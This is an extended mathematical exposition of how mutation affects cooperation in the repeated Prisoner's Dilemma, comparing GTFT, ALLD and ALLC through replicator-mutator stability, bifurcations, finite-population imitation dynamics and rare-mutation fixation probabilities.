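D is the product of the eigenvalues and T is their sum. If D is negative, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so the point is a saddle. The population returns to it after displacements in one direction and moves away after displacements in another. If D is positive, the point is stable when T is negative and unstable when T is positive. When T² is less than 4D, the eigenvalues are complex and the population spirals toward the point or away from it.

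Without mutation, the Jacobian at the ALLD corner of the running example is diagonal, with entries −0.07 and −0.7. Both eigenvalues are negative, so the corner is stable. Rare GTFT players disappear at a tenth of the rate of rare ALLC players. At the invasion barrier on the left side, where 26 per cent of players use GTFT and the rest use ALLD, the Jacobian is also diagonal, with entries 0.052 and −0.467, so the barrier is a saddle. ALLC players introduced there die out, but any change in the balance of ALLD and GTFT grows.

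Working with only y and z gives the Jacobian two eigenvalues. Keeping all three shares as variables would add a third, for a displacement that would stop the shares adding up to 1. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) discards such an eigenvalue by hand.

Without mutation, D is zero at each point of the neutral edge. One eigenvalue of the Jacobian is zero there, because a shift from GTFT to ALLC neither grows nor shrinks. The Jacobian alone does not determine how a small change to the equations affects such a line of points.

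Bauer and colleagues point out that mutation lowers both eigenvalues of the Jacobian by the mutation rate, compared with selection alone at the same composition. This makes rest points more stable, but mutation also moves them, so the Jacobian must be evaluated at their new positions.

### Small mutation near the ALLD corner

Suppose nearly everybody defects. Then x is close to 1, y and z are small, and products of small numbers can be left out. The two equations become

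dy/dt = −qc·y + μ/3,
dz/dt = −c·z + μ/3.

Selection removes GTFT players in proportion to their number while mutation supplies them at a constant rate. The two balance at

y = μ/(3qc) and z = μ/(3c).

In the running example, these frequencies are 4.8μ for GTFT and 0.48μ for ALLC, so a mutation rate of 0.001 maintains about 0.5% GTFT players and 0.05% ALLC players. GTFT is 1/q times as common as ALLC because it loses so little to defectors. The eigenvalues stay close to −0.07 and −0.7, so the fixed point is stable.

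The same balance works at any corner or side. If a missing strategy would grow at the rate g when rare, its share x_i at the new rest point satisfies gx_i + μ/3 = 0, so x_i = −μ/(3g). This is positive only if g is negative. At the ALLC corner a rare defector grows at the rate 0.7, so the share of defectors would have to be negative and the rest point leaves the triangle. Hofbauer shows this as part of a general pattern in which stable rest points on the boundary move inwards and some unstable ones move out. Schuster and Stadler developed a systematic method that treats mutation as a small disturbance and expands its effects in powers of a mutation parameter. The formulas here are the first terms of such a series.

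The saddle at the barrier also moves inwards, since ALLC cannot spread there. It gains 0.7μ of ALLC, and its share of GTFT falls by about 1.4μ. GTFT's share falls because mutation pulls it towards a third, which is above the barrier of 26 per cent, and so slightly favours GTFT.

### Small mutation near the neutral edge

Two processes on the neutral edge run at very different speeds. Defectors appear by mutation and selection removes them quickly, while the mix of GTFT and ALLC changes only as fast as mutation allows. We can therefore analyse the processes one at a time, first holding the mix fixed while the number of defectors settles.

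The payoffs behind the tolerance threshold z* put a rare defector at a disadvantage of

s(z) = (1 − c − q) − (1 − q)z,

which is 0.2 − 0.9z in the running example. It is positive as long as z is below z*. The share of defectors follows dx/dt = −s(z)x + μ/3 and soon settles at

x = μ/(3s(z)).

Now for the slow part. Let r = z/(y + z) be the share of ALLC among the players who are not defectors. The quotient rule gives its rate of change as (y·dz/dt − z·dy/dt)/(y + z)². Selection contributes yz(f_C − f_G) = −c(1 − q)x·yz to the numerator, and mutation contributes μ[y(1/3 − z) − z(1/3 − y)] = μ(y − z)/3. Since there are so few defectors, y + z is nearly 1 and r is nearly z, and so

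dz/dt = μ(1 − 2z)/3 − c(1 − q)x·z(1 − z).

Mutation pulls the mix towards half GTFT and half ALLC. Selection pulls it towards GTFT, with a strength proportional to the number of defectors. Substituting x = μ/(3s(z)), setting the rate to zero and cancelling μ/3 leaves

(1 − 2z)[(1 − c − q) − (1 − q)z] = c(1 − q)z(1 − z).

In the running example this equation is 2.43z² − 1.93z + 0.2 = 0, with roots 0.12 and 0.67. The root 0.67 is impossible because it lies above z*, where s(z) is negative and the formula for x gives a negative frequency of defectors. The new rest point therefore has about 12 per cent ALLC, 88 per cent GTFT and an ALLD frequency of 3.7μ.

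The equation has exactly one root between 0 and z* when q is below its ceiling of 1 − c. At z = 0 the left side is positive and the right side is zero. As z rises towards z* or 1/2, whichever comes first, the left side falls to zero while the right side rises, so they cross once. If z* is above 1/2, they do not cross again between 1/2 and z*, because only the left side is negative there.

The point is stable. For μ = 0.001, the Jacobian has rows (−0.145, −0.145) and (0.057, 0.054), so its trace is −0.091, its determinant is 0.00044, and its eigenvalues are about −0.086 and −0.005. Surplus defectors disappear in about 12 units of time, the timescale set by the eigenvalue −0.086. The mix of GTFT and ALLC returns to 12 per cent more slowly, over about 200 units, because the other eigenvalue is only about −5μ.

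| Cost c | Generosity q | Tolerance threshold z* | ALLC at the stable point | ALLD at the stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 26% | 14% | 2.9μ |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 22% | 12% | 3.7μ |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 13% | 7% | 7.7μ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 44% | 25% | 1.9μ |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% | 38% | 1.3μ |

At the stable point in each row, ALLC is at a little over half the level that would let defectors spread. The few defectors present keep it there. If mutation only exchanged GTFT and ALLC players, the mix would move towards equal shares of the two, which at c = 0.7 would put ALLC far above that level. But as ALLC becomes more common, defectors do less badly and their number rises. This increases GTFT's advantage over ALLC, so ALLC becomes less common again.

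### Why the limit is not the same as no mutation

The share of ALLC at this point does not depend on μ, as long as μ is small. Halving the mutation rate halves the supply of new ALLC players, but it also halves the number of defectors and therefore the selection against ALLC. The two effects still balance at the same share of ALLC, though the population takes twice as long to reach it.

When μ is zero, nothing moves the population along the edge, so it can stay forever at 5 per cent ALLC or at 20 per cent, depending on where it started. When μ is one in a million, it ends at 12 per cent from either start, after a few hundred thousand units of time. A sufficiently small mutation rate therefore makes no visible difference over any fixed period to a population resting below the threshold, though any positive rate eventually does.

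Bauer and colleagues study such limits in general. At a rest point with mutation, the equation gives f_i − f̄ = μ(1 − 1/(3x_i)), so no strategy can earn more than μ above the average. In the limit as μ goes to zero, no strategy can earn more than the average, so the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. They prove this for several interacting populations, but the same algebra works for one. This result rules out the part of the edge above z* but does not determine which point below z* the population approaches. In one of their examples, a game with a line of Nash equilibria, the limit depends on how mutants divide among the strategies. The same is true here, so the figure of 12 per cent applies specifically to uniform mutation.

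Lindgren and Verendel found that a little mutation can matter even more in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where every Nash equilibrium has the players defecting from the start. With a simple set of strategies and a sufficiently small mutation rate, the population has a stable rest point at such an equilibrium. When they added strategies that try to restart cooperation and strategies that respond to the attempt, numerical solutions for many payoff values kept oscillating, however small they made the mutation rate.

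With GTFT and small μ, the equation has two stable rest points, one at nearly all ALLD and one at 88 per cent GTFT, with the saddle between them. The starting composition determines which one the population reaches, much as it did without mutation. A population of GTFT and ALLC with more than 22 per cent ALLC no longer persists, because mutation supplies defectors who exploit it. These defectors either take over or reduce the share of ALLC to below 22 per cent, after which it slowly settles at 12 per cent.

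### Larger mutation rates and the saddle-node bifurcation

The approximations above fail when μ is no longer small, but there is an exact way to find every rest point. In the running example, setting dy/dt to zero gives

x/μ = (y − 1/3) / [y(0.27y − 0.07)],

and setting dz/dt to zero gives

z = 1 / {3[1 + (x/μ)(0.7 − 0.27y)]}.

For a given value of y, the first formula gives x/μ, the second gives z, and x is the rest of the population. Dividing x by x/μ gives the mutation rate at which this composition is a rest point. Since x/μ has to be positive, y must be above 1/3 or below 0.26.

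As y increases from 0 to 0.26, the mutation rate obtained in this way rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.0205 at y = 0.17, then falls back to 0. Each lower mutation rate therefore occurs at two points, the defectors' stable point and the saddle. These points approach each other as μ increases and meet at μ = 0.0205, where the population is about 82 per cent ALLD, 17 per cent GTFT and 1 per cent ALLC. At higher mutation rates, neither point exists.

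A bifurcation is a change of this sort in the number or stability of rest points as a parameter passes a critical value. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable point collides with a saddle. The Jacobian determinant D is positive at the stable point and negative at the saddle, so it must be zero where they meet. D approaching zero at the stable point can therefore warn of the collision.

Above y = 1/3, each mutation rate μ has one rest point. It is near 88 per cent GTFT when μ is close to zero and moves towards the centre of the triangle as μ grows.

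| μ | ALLD at the defectors' stable point | GTFT at the saddle | ALLD, GTFT and ALLC at the other stable point | Cooperation rate at the other stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 26% | under 1%, 87%, 12% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 24% | 4%, 84%, 12% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 19% | 8%, 81%, 11% | 86% |
| 0.05 | none | none | 23%, 67%, 10% | 64% |
| 0.1 | none | none | 49%, 43%, 9% | 33% |
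| 0.2 | none | none | 51%, 36%, 13% | 32% |
| 1 | none | none | 40%, 34%, 27% | 49% |

If the mutation rate rises slowly from zero in a population of defectors, GTFT players accumulate. Just past a rate of 0.0205, the defectors' stable point disappears, GTFT players are numerous enough to grow by themselves, and the population moves to about 80 per cent GTFT. Lowering the rate again does not reverse this change. The defectors' point reappears, but the population stays at the other stable point, where the share of GTFT rises to 88 per cent as the rate falls.

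More mutation is no help to a population that already cooperates. The cooperation rate at the other stable point falls from nearly 1 to about a third between μ = 0 and μ = 0.1, as mutation supplies defectors together with ALLC players for them to exploit. It rises again at still higher rates because payoffs lose their influence. For very large μ the shares are approximately

x_i = 1/3 + (f_i − f̄)/(3μ),

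with the payoffs taken at the centre of the triangle. ALLD earns 0.2 more than average there, so at μ = 10 its share is still 34 per cent, and the cooperation rate approaches the 0.57 of a population that chooses at random. That there is a single, stable rest point at high mutation rates is no accident of this game. Bauer and colleagues prove it for every game in their class, and the reason is the μ that mutation subtracts from each eigenvalue.

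### The Hopf bifurcation, and why there are no cycles here

A rest point can also lose its stability without meeting another one. Suppose the eigenvalues are complex and the trace is negative, so the population spirals inwards. If a parameter change makes the trace positive while D stays positive, the population spirals outwards instead. Usually it then settles into a stable limit cycle, a closed loop around the rest point that starts small and grows as the parameter changes further. This case is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation.

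Hofbauer analysed an example with three genetic types. An individual that inherits the same type from both parents has an advantage s, and each type mutates only into the next one around a circle, at rate ε. The centre of the triangle is a rest point, and its eigenvalues have real part s/3 − 3ε/2. When ε is larger than 2s/9, the real part is negative and the population spirals into the centre. Just below 2s/9, the centre is unstable and the population follows a cycle forever. At ε = s/6, three saddle-node bifurcations occur at once on this cycle and destroy it. For weaker mutation, the population ends at one of three stable points, each dominated by a different type.

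In Hofbauer's model, neither selection alone nor selection with mutation rates that depend only on the target type produces such cycles. With such mutation rates, he found that the average payoff plus a mutation term always increases until the population comes to rest. Uniform mutation meets his condition, but his proof also assumes that the two partners in every pairing receive the same payoff, as two genes in one body do. When ALLD meets ALLC, ALLD earns 1 and ALLC earns −0.7, so the theorem leaves open whether the GTFT population can cycle. Toupo and colleagues found Hopf bifurcations with plain TFT when TFT players' payoffs are slightly reduced because their strategy is more complicated.

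For GTFT, another test, the Bendixson-Dulac criterion, settles whether closed loops exist. Multiplying dy/dt and dz/dt by a positive function w of the composition changes the speed along each trajectory but not its path. The divergence of the rescaled flow is the slope of w·dy/dt with respect to y plus the slope of w·dz/dt with respect to z, and it measures whether the flow spreads out or contracts. Because no trajectory crosses a closed loop, the divergence inside one must average zero. If the divergence is negative everywhere, there can be no loop.

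A suitable choice is w = 1/(x·y^α·z^γ), with α = 1 + 1/(1 − q) and γ = 1 − q/(1 − q). The contributions of selection then cancel exactly, whatever the cost c, and what remains is

μw[2 − (1/x + α/y + γ/z)/3].

For q = 0.1 the exponents are α = 2.11 and γ = 0.89. The sum 1/x + α/y + γ/z has a minimum of 11.5, reached when the shares are proportional to the square roots of 1, α and γ, so the bracket is at most −1.8. The same argument works for any generosity up to one half, so no mutation rate produces a cycle in the running example. It also rules out a Hopf bifurcation directly, because the trace of the Jacobian at a rest point equals μ times the bracket and is always negative.

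With q = 0.1, a population that follows this equation therefore always reaches an equilibrium. At small μ, it stays forever at whichever of the two stable points it reaches. In a finite population, however, chance can move it from one to the other.

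## Finite populations and the long-run distribution over the triangle

In a population of 100 players, players are paired at random to compare payoffs, and a few chance imitations can shift the composition by several percentage points. Two populations that start with the same composition can therefore end up with very different ones. However, the fraction of time a population spends at each composition over a very long period is predictable.

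### How a player revises a strategy

In the process of Tkadlec and colleagues, each player's payoff is their average payoff against the other N − 1 players. A player who revises, called the focal player, does the following.

1. With probability u, the focal player adopts one of the three strategies at random.
2. Otherwise the focal player picks a random role model from the population and compares their own payoff π_F with the role model's payoff π_R.
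3. The focal player copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/[1 + exp(β(π_F − π_R))] and otherwise changes nothing.

The expression in the third step is the Fermi function from physics. It equals 1/2 when the two payoffs are equal, so players copy an equally successful strategy half the time. They also sometimes copy strategies that earn less, but this becomes rarer as β grows and never happens in the limit β → ∞.

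In the running example with β = 10 and a population of 50 ALLD, 30 GTFT and 20 ALLC players, a defector earns 0.232, a GTFT player 0.113 and an ALLC player −0.205. An ALLC player who looks at a defector switches to ALLD with probability 0.99, and a GTFT player who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.77. A defector who looks at a GTFT player switches to GTFT with probability 0.23, even though GTFT earns less.

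A lone GTFT player among 99 defectors earns 0.071 less than they do, but a defector who looks at that player still copies GTFT with probability 0.33. A defector who looks at a lone ALLC player copies ALLC only about once in 1,200 times.

The thresholds shift slightly in a small population because players do not meet themselves. With only ALLD and GTFT present, 28 of 100 players must be GTFT for GTFT players to earn more than defectors, compared with just under 26 per cent in an infinite population.

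Payoffs affect the direction of switching but not its total amount. The probability that an ALLC player copies a defector and the probability that a defector copies an ALLC player always add up to 1, so if the first is 0.99, the second is 0.01. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012), in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations*, point out that for any rule with this property, the random noise at a given composition does not depend on the game. Raising β therefore strengthens selection without reducing the noise.

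### One player at a time or everyone together

Tkadlec and colleagues use two versions of this process. In the Moran type, one randomly chosen player revises in each step. In the Wright-Fisher type, all players revise at once, each comparing payoffs from the same current population, so one step is a whole generation. They use the Moran type for proofs and the Wright-Fisher type for simulations because it is faster, and they report similar results from both.

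Both names come from population genetics, where the processes work by birth and death. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues used the Moran process for games in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. In this process, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness in the Moran process cannot be negative, whereas the comparison rule also works with this game's negative payoffs.

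The two versions differ a little in how much chance matters. If payoffs are equal and mutation is rare, a generation of simultaneous revisions produces three quarters of the variance that N successive revisions produce. The difference is too small to change the broad picture, but a given u does not have exactly the same effect in both versions.

### A Markov chain on 5,151 compositions

The probability of moving from one of the 5,151 possible compositions to another depends only on the present composition, so the process is a Markov chain. Under one-at-a-time updating, a population in the interior of the triangle can move to six neighbouring compositions or stay where it is. When everybody revises together and u is above 0, the population can jump from any composition to any other, although most jumps are extremely unlikely.

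Without mutation, the chain eventually gets stuck at a corner of the triangle, and which corner depends on its starting point and on chance.

With any positive u, however, a series of mutations can turn any composition into any other, so the chain cannot get stuck. The composition can also stay the same for a step, so the chain is not periodic. The *Appendix* on ergodic Markov chains in an online game theory textbook states that a finite chain with these two properties has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run, wherever it started.

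The textbook's example is a town where rain follows a sunny day with probability 0.3 and sun follows a rainy day with probability 0.6. In the long run, changes from sun to rain must be as frequent as changes from rain to sun. If s is the long-run share of sunny days, then 0.3s = 0.6(1 − s), so s = 2/3, whatever the weather was on the first day.

At low mutation rates, the replicator-mutator equation has two stable points, and the initial strategy frequencies determine which one the population settles at permanently. A finite population with the same payoffs, however, visits the areas around both.

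### Computing the distribution

The calculation for the town also works for the triangle. For every composition, the probability of arriving must equal the probability of leaving. This gives 5,151 linear equations, one of which follows from the others, so we replace it with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and solve the system.

The long-run distribution is harder to compute under simultaneous updating than under one-at-a-time updating. The table of transition probabilities has 26.5 million entries. Under one-at-a-time updating, at most seven entries in each row are above zero, about 36,000 in total, and a computer can skip the rest. Under simultaneous updating, none of the entries is zero. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) note in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that the time to solve such a dense system typically grows with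 the cube of the number of states. Doubling the population to 200 players raises the number of states to 20,301, so solving the dense system would take about sixty times as long.

The long-run distribution is much easier to calculate with two strategies, because the population then moves along a line and each step up must be as frequent in the long run as the step back down. Hindersin and colleagues use this to get each probability from the one before it by a single multiplication. This method does not work on the triangle, where a population can leave a composition in one direction and return from another.

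The alternative is to simulate the process for a very long time and count how often the population visits each state. Tkadlec and colleagues did this for strategies from the full square, running at least a billion updates at each setting. Counting works for any kind of updating and needs little memory, but the run has to be long enough for the population to cross between different parts of the triangle many times. If a crossing takes longer than the run, the result depends on where the population started, and you can't tell this from the output. Solving the equations avoids this risk.

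*Data and Code for "Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity"* (Tkadlec, 2023) contains the Python script used in the study. *DyPy* (Nande, Ferdowsian and colleagues, 2020) is a free package that simulates Moran, Wright-Fisher and replicator dynamics for any game with a payoff table. Users can also define their own updating rule, which they would need to do for the Fermi function.

Traulsen and colleagues propose a method for large populations whose computing time does not depend on the population size, N. They add random noise to the deterministic equation, with a strength that shrinks as 1/√N. In one calculation with 10,000 players, a direct simulation took 1,418 hours and their method took 49 minutes. They tested it on rock-paper-scissors with mutation and found excellent agreement with simulations as long as the mutation rate was above about 1/N. Below that, a real population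 spends long periods without one or two of the strategies, which the method does not capture well.

For 100 players, 1/N is 0.01, in the middle of the range that Tkadlec and colleagues studied. At much lower mutation rates, the population is nearly always uniform, so a chain with only the three corners as states can replace the full one. Tkadlec and colleagues say that simulations based on this shortcut are often many orders of magnitude faster, which helps explain why so much earlier work on direct reciprocity assumed rare mutation.

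### Why peaks and rest points can differ

A peak of the stationary distribution need not be a stable rest point of the deterministic equation, and switching the payoffs off shows why.

At β = 0, only mutation has a direction. In an infinite population it moves every composition to the centre of the triangle, however small the mutation rate. In a finite population, players also go on copying one another at random. Under one-at-a-time updating, the long-run probability of a composition (x, y, z) is then approximately proportional to

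(xyz)^(a − 1), with a = 2Nu/3.

For 100 players, a equals 1 at u = 0.015, and every composition is about equally likely. At higher mutation rates the distribution has a peak at the centre. At lower rates it has peaks at the three corners, and the least likely composition is the centre, where every population ends up under the deterministic equation. The average share of each strategy is a third at every mutation rate, so the rest point matches the average even when a typical population is far from it.

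Something similar happens near the neutral edge, where the replicator-mutator equation with little mutation has a stable point at 12 per cent ALLC. The force that returns the population to this point is weak because it comes from that small amount of mutation. At u = 0.01 in the running example, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of the ALLC share at about 10 percentage points, so a rise of one standard deviation takes the population to the tolerance threshold of 22 per cent, where defectors can invade. At u = 0.1 the standard deviation is only about 3 points.

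A third reason is that a deterministic equation doesn't show how much weight each stable point has in the long-run distribution. If there are two stable points, their weights depend on how easily chance carries the population from each to the other. The size of a point's basin of attraction is a poor guide to this. A point may attract more than half the triangle but be almost absent from the long-run distribution, because populations leave it a thousand times more readily than they return. In other games, chance can even keep a population cycling around a point that is stable in the deterministic equation.

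In a finite population of any size, the initial mix of strategies eventually stops mattering, but for large N this may take far longer than any simulation runs.

### From the finite population to an equation

The deterministic equation for these players follows from counting the expected changes in one revision. Strategy i gains a player from strategy j when the focal player uses j, the role model uses i and the focal player copies. It loses one in the reverse case. In a large population both pairings have probability x_i x_j, and the difference between the two copying probabilities is

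1/[1 + exp(−β(f_i − f_j))] − 1/[1 + exp(β(f_i − f_j))] = tanh(β(f_i − f_j)/2).

The function tanh is close to its argument when that is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. If a unit of time contains one revision per player on average, adding up all pairs and including mutation gives

dx_i/dt = (1 − u) Σ_j x_i x_j tanh(β(f_i − f_j)/2) + u(1/3 − x_i).

*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) contains the same expression for two strategies and no mutation. Simultaneous updating has the same rest points because the expected change over a generation is the same.

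For small payoff differences, tanh(β(f_i − f_j)/2) is approximately β(f_i − f_j)/2, and the sum becomes (β/2)x_i(f_i − f̄). Measuring time in units that make the coefficient of selection equal to 1 then turns the equation into

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄) + μ(1/3 − x_i), with μ = 2u/[(1 − u)β].

This is the additive replicator-mutator equation, and the formula for μ converts between the two mutation rates. Nowak and colleagues note that the intensity of selection, β, changes only the speed of the replicator dynamics. With mutation, its effect is no longer limited to speed, because doubling β halves μ. At β = 10, a mutation probability of u = 0.01 corresponds to μ = 0.002, and u = 0.1 corresponds to μ = 0.022.

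Other revision rules lead to other equations. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* starts from a birth-death process in which offspring may mutate, and derives a version of the replicator-mutator equation in which selection works faster when average fitness is low. Bladon and colleagues stress in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* that the standard replicator-mutator equation is not the limit of every such process. The additive form appears here because mutation is a separate event in the process of Tkadlec and colleagues, whereas in the processes Bladon and colleagues study it happens only when somebody reproduces.

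### Where the approximation fails at β = 10

Some payoff differences in the running example are too large for the last step. At β = 10, the approximation replaces tanh(5d) with 5d, where d is the payoff difference. For d = 0.07, the disadvantage of a rare GTFT player among defectors, the two values are close, at 0.34 and 0.35. For d = 0.7, the disadvantage of a rare ALLC player, they are 1.0 and 3.5. The probability of copying cannot exceed 1, so increasing an already large payoff difference has little effect.

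A population of defectors therefore loses its ALLC mutants less than a third as fast as the replicator-mutator equation implies, so mutation maintains about 3.5 times as many of them. These extra ALLC players raise the defectors' payoff. GTFT also gains less from its large payoff advantage over ALLC. In the replicator equation, that advantage made up for most of the harm that ALLC players do to GTFT by raising the defectors' payoff.

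The table gives the share of ALLD at the numerically computed stable points of both equations, with μ converted from u by the formula above.

| u | Defectors' point, with tanh | Defectors' point, approximation | Cooperative point, with tanh | Cooperative point, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 85% | none | 9% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 70% | none | 27% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 61% | none | none | 44% |

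The two equations agree well up to u = 0.05. At μ = 0.0205 (u = 0.093), the defectors' point of the replicator-mutator equation collides with the saddle and disappears. In the equation with tanh, the defectors' point survives at every mutation rate and moves gradually towards the centre of the triangle. The cooperative point of that equation meets the saddle and disappears at u of about 0.22, where the population is roughly 40 per cent ALLD, 51 per cent GTFT and 9 per cent ALLC.

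The replicator-mutator equation thus suggests that a population can escape from defection, but an infinite population following the Fermi rule at β = 10 could not. Under the Fermi rule, a large population of defectors stays near the stable point for defection as the mutation rate rises. At the mutation rates where cooperation is also stable, only chance can move the population to cooperation.

The simulations fit the equation with tanh better than they fit the approximation. At u of about 0.16, Tkadlec and colleagues found peaks near both ALLD and GTFT. The equation with tanh has two stable points at that rate, while the approximation has only one.

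### Weak selection at any mutation rate

*Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2009) gives an exact theory for large finite populations at any mutation rate, provided selection is weak enough. It starts from the neutral population described above, in which each strategy has an average share of a third, and calculates how these averages change when payoffs have a slight effect. The paper works mainly with the Moran process but shows that the result also holds for pairwise comparison with the Fermi function.

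Write a_ki for the payoff of strategy k against strategy i. For three strategies, they define

L_k = (1/3) Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii),
H_k = (1/9) Σ_i Σ_j (a_kj − a_ij),

and show that the average share of strategy k is above a third when

L_k + N·u·H_k > 0.

When mutation is rare, the population mostly consists of a single strategy and each takeover involves only two, so the outcome depends on L_k, which measures how well strategy k does in such contests. When mutation is frequent, all three shares stay near a third, so the outcome depends on H_k, the payoff of strategy k at the centre of the triangle minus the population average there.

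For ALLD, the comparison with GTFT gives 0 + 0.1 + 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.13, and the comparison with ALLC gives 0 + 1 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. The sum is 1.27, and a third of that is 0.423. The other values are calculated the same way. The last column gives the average shares for Nβ = 0.1 when mutation is very rare.

| | L | H | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.423 | 0.197 | 34.0% |
| GTFT | 0.043 | 0.007 | 33.4% |
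| ALLC | −0.467 | −0.203 | 32.6% |

ALLD has the highest value in both columns, so it is the most common strategy at every mutation rate. GTFT is also above a third at every rate, but only slightly, and ALLC is always below a third.

In the comparison process of Antal and colleagues, one of the two players always adopts the other's strategy, and mutation may occur when it does. In the process of Tkadlec and colleagues, a comparison under weak selection leads to copying only about half the time, so mutation is about twice as frequent relative to copying. With one-at-a-time updating and small u, this replaces Nu with about 2Nu in the criterion. The ranking stays the same because it does not depend on u.

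Antal and colleagues also apply their criterion to ALLC, ALLD and plain TFT in a game of m rounds. For m = 10 the average payoffs per round equal those of the running example, so their thresholds can serve as a check. They find that TFT overtakes ALLD when the benefit is more than (2m + 1)/(m − 1) times the cost, for both rare and frequent mutation. With ten rounds the cost must be below 0.43, and c = 0.7 is well above this limit.

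Without ALLC, GTFT would make up more than half of the population on average. Its sum against ALLD alone is positive, at 0.13, and Antal and colleagues report that with two strategies the more common one is the same at every mutation rate and, for pairwise comparison, at every strength of selection. Adding ALLC puts ALLD ahead, even though ALLC does worse than either of the other two.

Antal and colleagues describe a similar reversal that favors cooperators instead. In one example, defectors beat cooperators when only those two strategies are present. Adding "loners", who stay out of the game and lose to both, makes cooperators the most common strategy when mutation is rare, because cooperators gain far more than defectors do from replacing loners. In the running example, defectors benefit in this way from ALLC, because no strategy does better against ALLC than they do.

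The theory requires Nβ to be far below 1, but Nβ is 1,000 in the running example, so the theory does not predict what the simulated players do. It does show that the right amount of mutation cannot give GTFT a majority without stronger selection. Under weak selection every strategy's share stays near a third, so defectors always have plenty of ALLC players to exploit. With stronger selection, ALLC can become rare soon enough to leave mainly GTFT and defectors, and GTFT then wins if its share is above about 26 per cent.

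## Very rare mutation: why the population is nearly always all defectors

In the running example, if mutants are so rare that the population always becomes uniform again before the next one appears, it consists entirely of defectors about 99.95 per cent of the time. Defectors almost never defeat GTFT directly, but unconditional cooperators replace GTFT by chance, and defectors then replace the unconditional cooperators.

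### From 5,151 compositions to three

A mutant moves a uniform population one step along a side of the triangle, where only two strategies are present. Copying continues until the mutant's strategy dies out or takes over, and the chance that it takes over is its fixation probability. In the rare-mutation limit, one of the two strategies always dies out before the next mutant appears, so the population is nearly always at a corner.

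In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved that one can then replace the full Markov chain with a smaller chain on the corners alone. In the smaller chain, the probability of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the probability that a j mutant appears, times its fixation probability. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the stationary distribution of the full chain approaches that of the smaller one. The theorem requires that copying alone never brings back a lost strategy, that it always ends in a uniform population, and that two simultaneous mutants are negligibly rare compared with one.

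The proof tracks the population only when everyone plays the same strategy. The probability that a contest between strategies outlasts a given time falls exponentially with that time, at a rate that does not depend on the mutation rate. The chance that a second mutant appears before a contest ends therefore approaches zero as the mutation rate does.

The dynamics in the interior of the triangle therefore have no effect on the limit. If mutants appear with a small probability ε, the population spends a fraction of its time of order ε on the sides and even less in the interior. The horizontal line that decides the outcome under the replicator equation matters here only where it meets the left side, at the invasion barrier.

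The overall mutation rate also cancels out, but differences between the strategies' mutation rates still affect the result. In one three-strategy example, Fudenberg and Imhof made players of one strategy a hundred times less likely to mutate than players of the other two. In a population of ten, this raised that strategy's share from 6 to 87 per cent.

McAvoy (2015) gave another proof, which also covers some processes in which not every state can be reached from every other. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the method to games between several populations with different roles.

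### The fixation probability

Suppose k players use the mutant's strategy and the rest use the resident strategy. Let Δ_k be the residents' payoff minus the mutants' payoff. A resident is as likely to look at a mutant as a mutant is to look at a resident, so only the copying probabilities matter. Under the Fermi function, the number of mutants is γ_k = exp(βΔ_k) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one.

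Let h_k be the probability that k mutants eventually take over. It must equal the average of h_(k+1) and h_(k−1), weighted by the chances that the next change is a gain or a loss. Rearranging gives

h_(k+1) − h_k = γ_k(h_k − h_(k−1)).

Each increment of h is therefore γ_k times the one before it. Because h_0 = 0 and h_N = 1, the increments h_1, γ_1h_1, γ_1γ_2h_1 and so on add up to 1. The fixation probability of a single mutant is therefore

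ρ = h_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)).

If payoffs are equal, every γ_k is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours a takeover when ρ is above this neutral value.

### The running example

Take k GTFT players in a population of 100, with the rest defectors. Each defector meets the k GTFT players among 99 partners and earns 0.1k/99. Each GTFT player meets k − 1 others of its kind and 100 − k defectors, and earns [0.3(k − 1) − 0.07(100 − k)]/99. The defectors' lead is

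Δ_k = (7.3 − 0.27k)/99.

The defectors lead up to k = 27, so until then each new factor in the formula is above 1 and the products grow. With β = 10, the largest product is e^9.6, or about 14,800, and later ones shrink. The sum is about 15 times its largest term, or 225,000, so about one GTFT mutant in 225,000 takes over a population of defectors.

When ALLD meets ALLC, its lead is 70.3/99, or 0.71, whatever the mix. A lone defector among unconditional cooperators is therefore about 1,200 times as likely to gain its first imitator as to disappear. The six fixation probabilities are:

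| Residents | Mutant | Probability that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | GTFT | 1 in 225,000 |
| ALLD | ALLC | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁶ |
| GTFT | ALLC | 1 in 100 |
| GTFT | ALLD | about 5 × 10⁻³³ |
| ALLC | ALLD | 99.9% |
| ALLC | GTFT | 1 in 100 |

Under uniform mutation, all types of mutant appear equally often, so how long a population lasts is proportional to the number of mutants that fail to take it over. A population of defectors (ALLD) outlasts about 225,000 GTFT mutants on average. A GTFT population outlasts about 100 ALLC mutants, and an ALLC population usually falls to the first defector. The times spent as all ALLD, all GTFT and all ALLC are therefore in the ratio 225,000 : 100 : 1. The population is all ALLD 99.95 per cent of the time, all GTFT just under 0.05 per cent of the time, and all ALLC for a tiny remainder.

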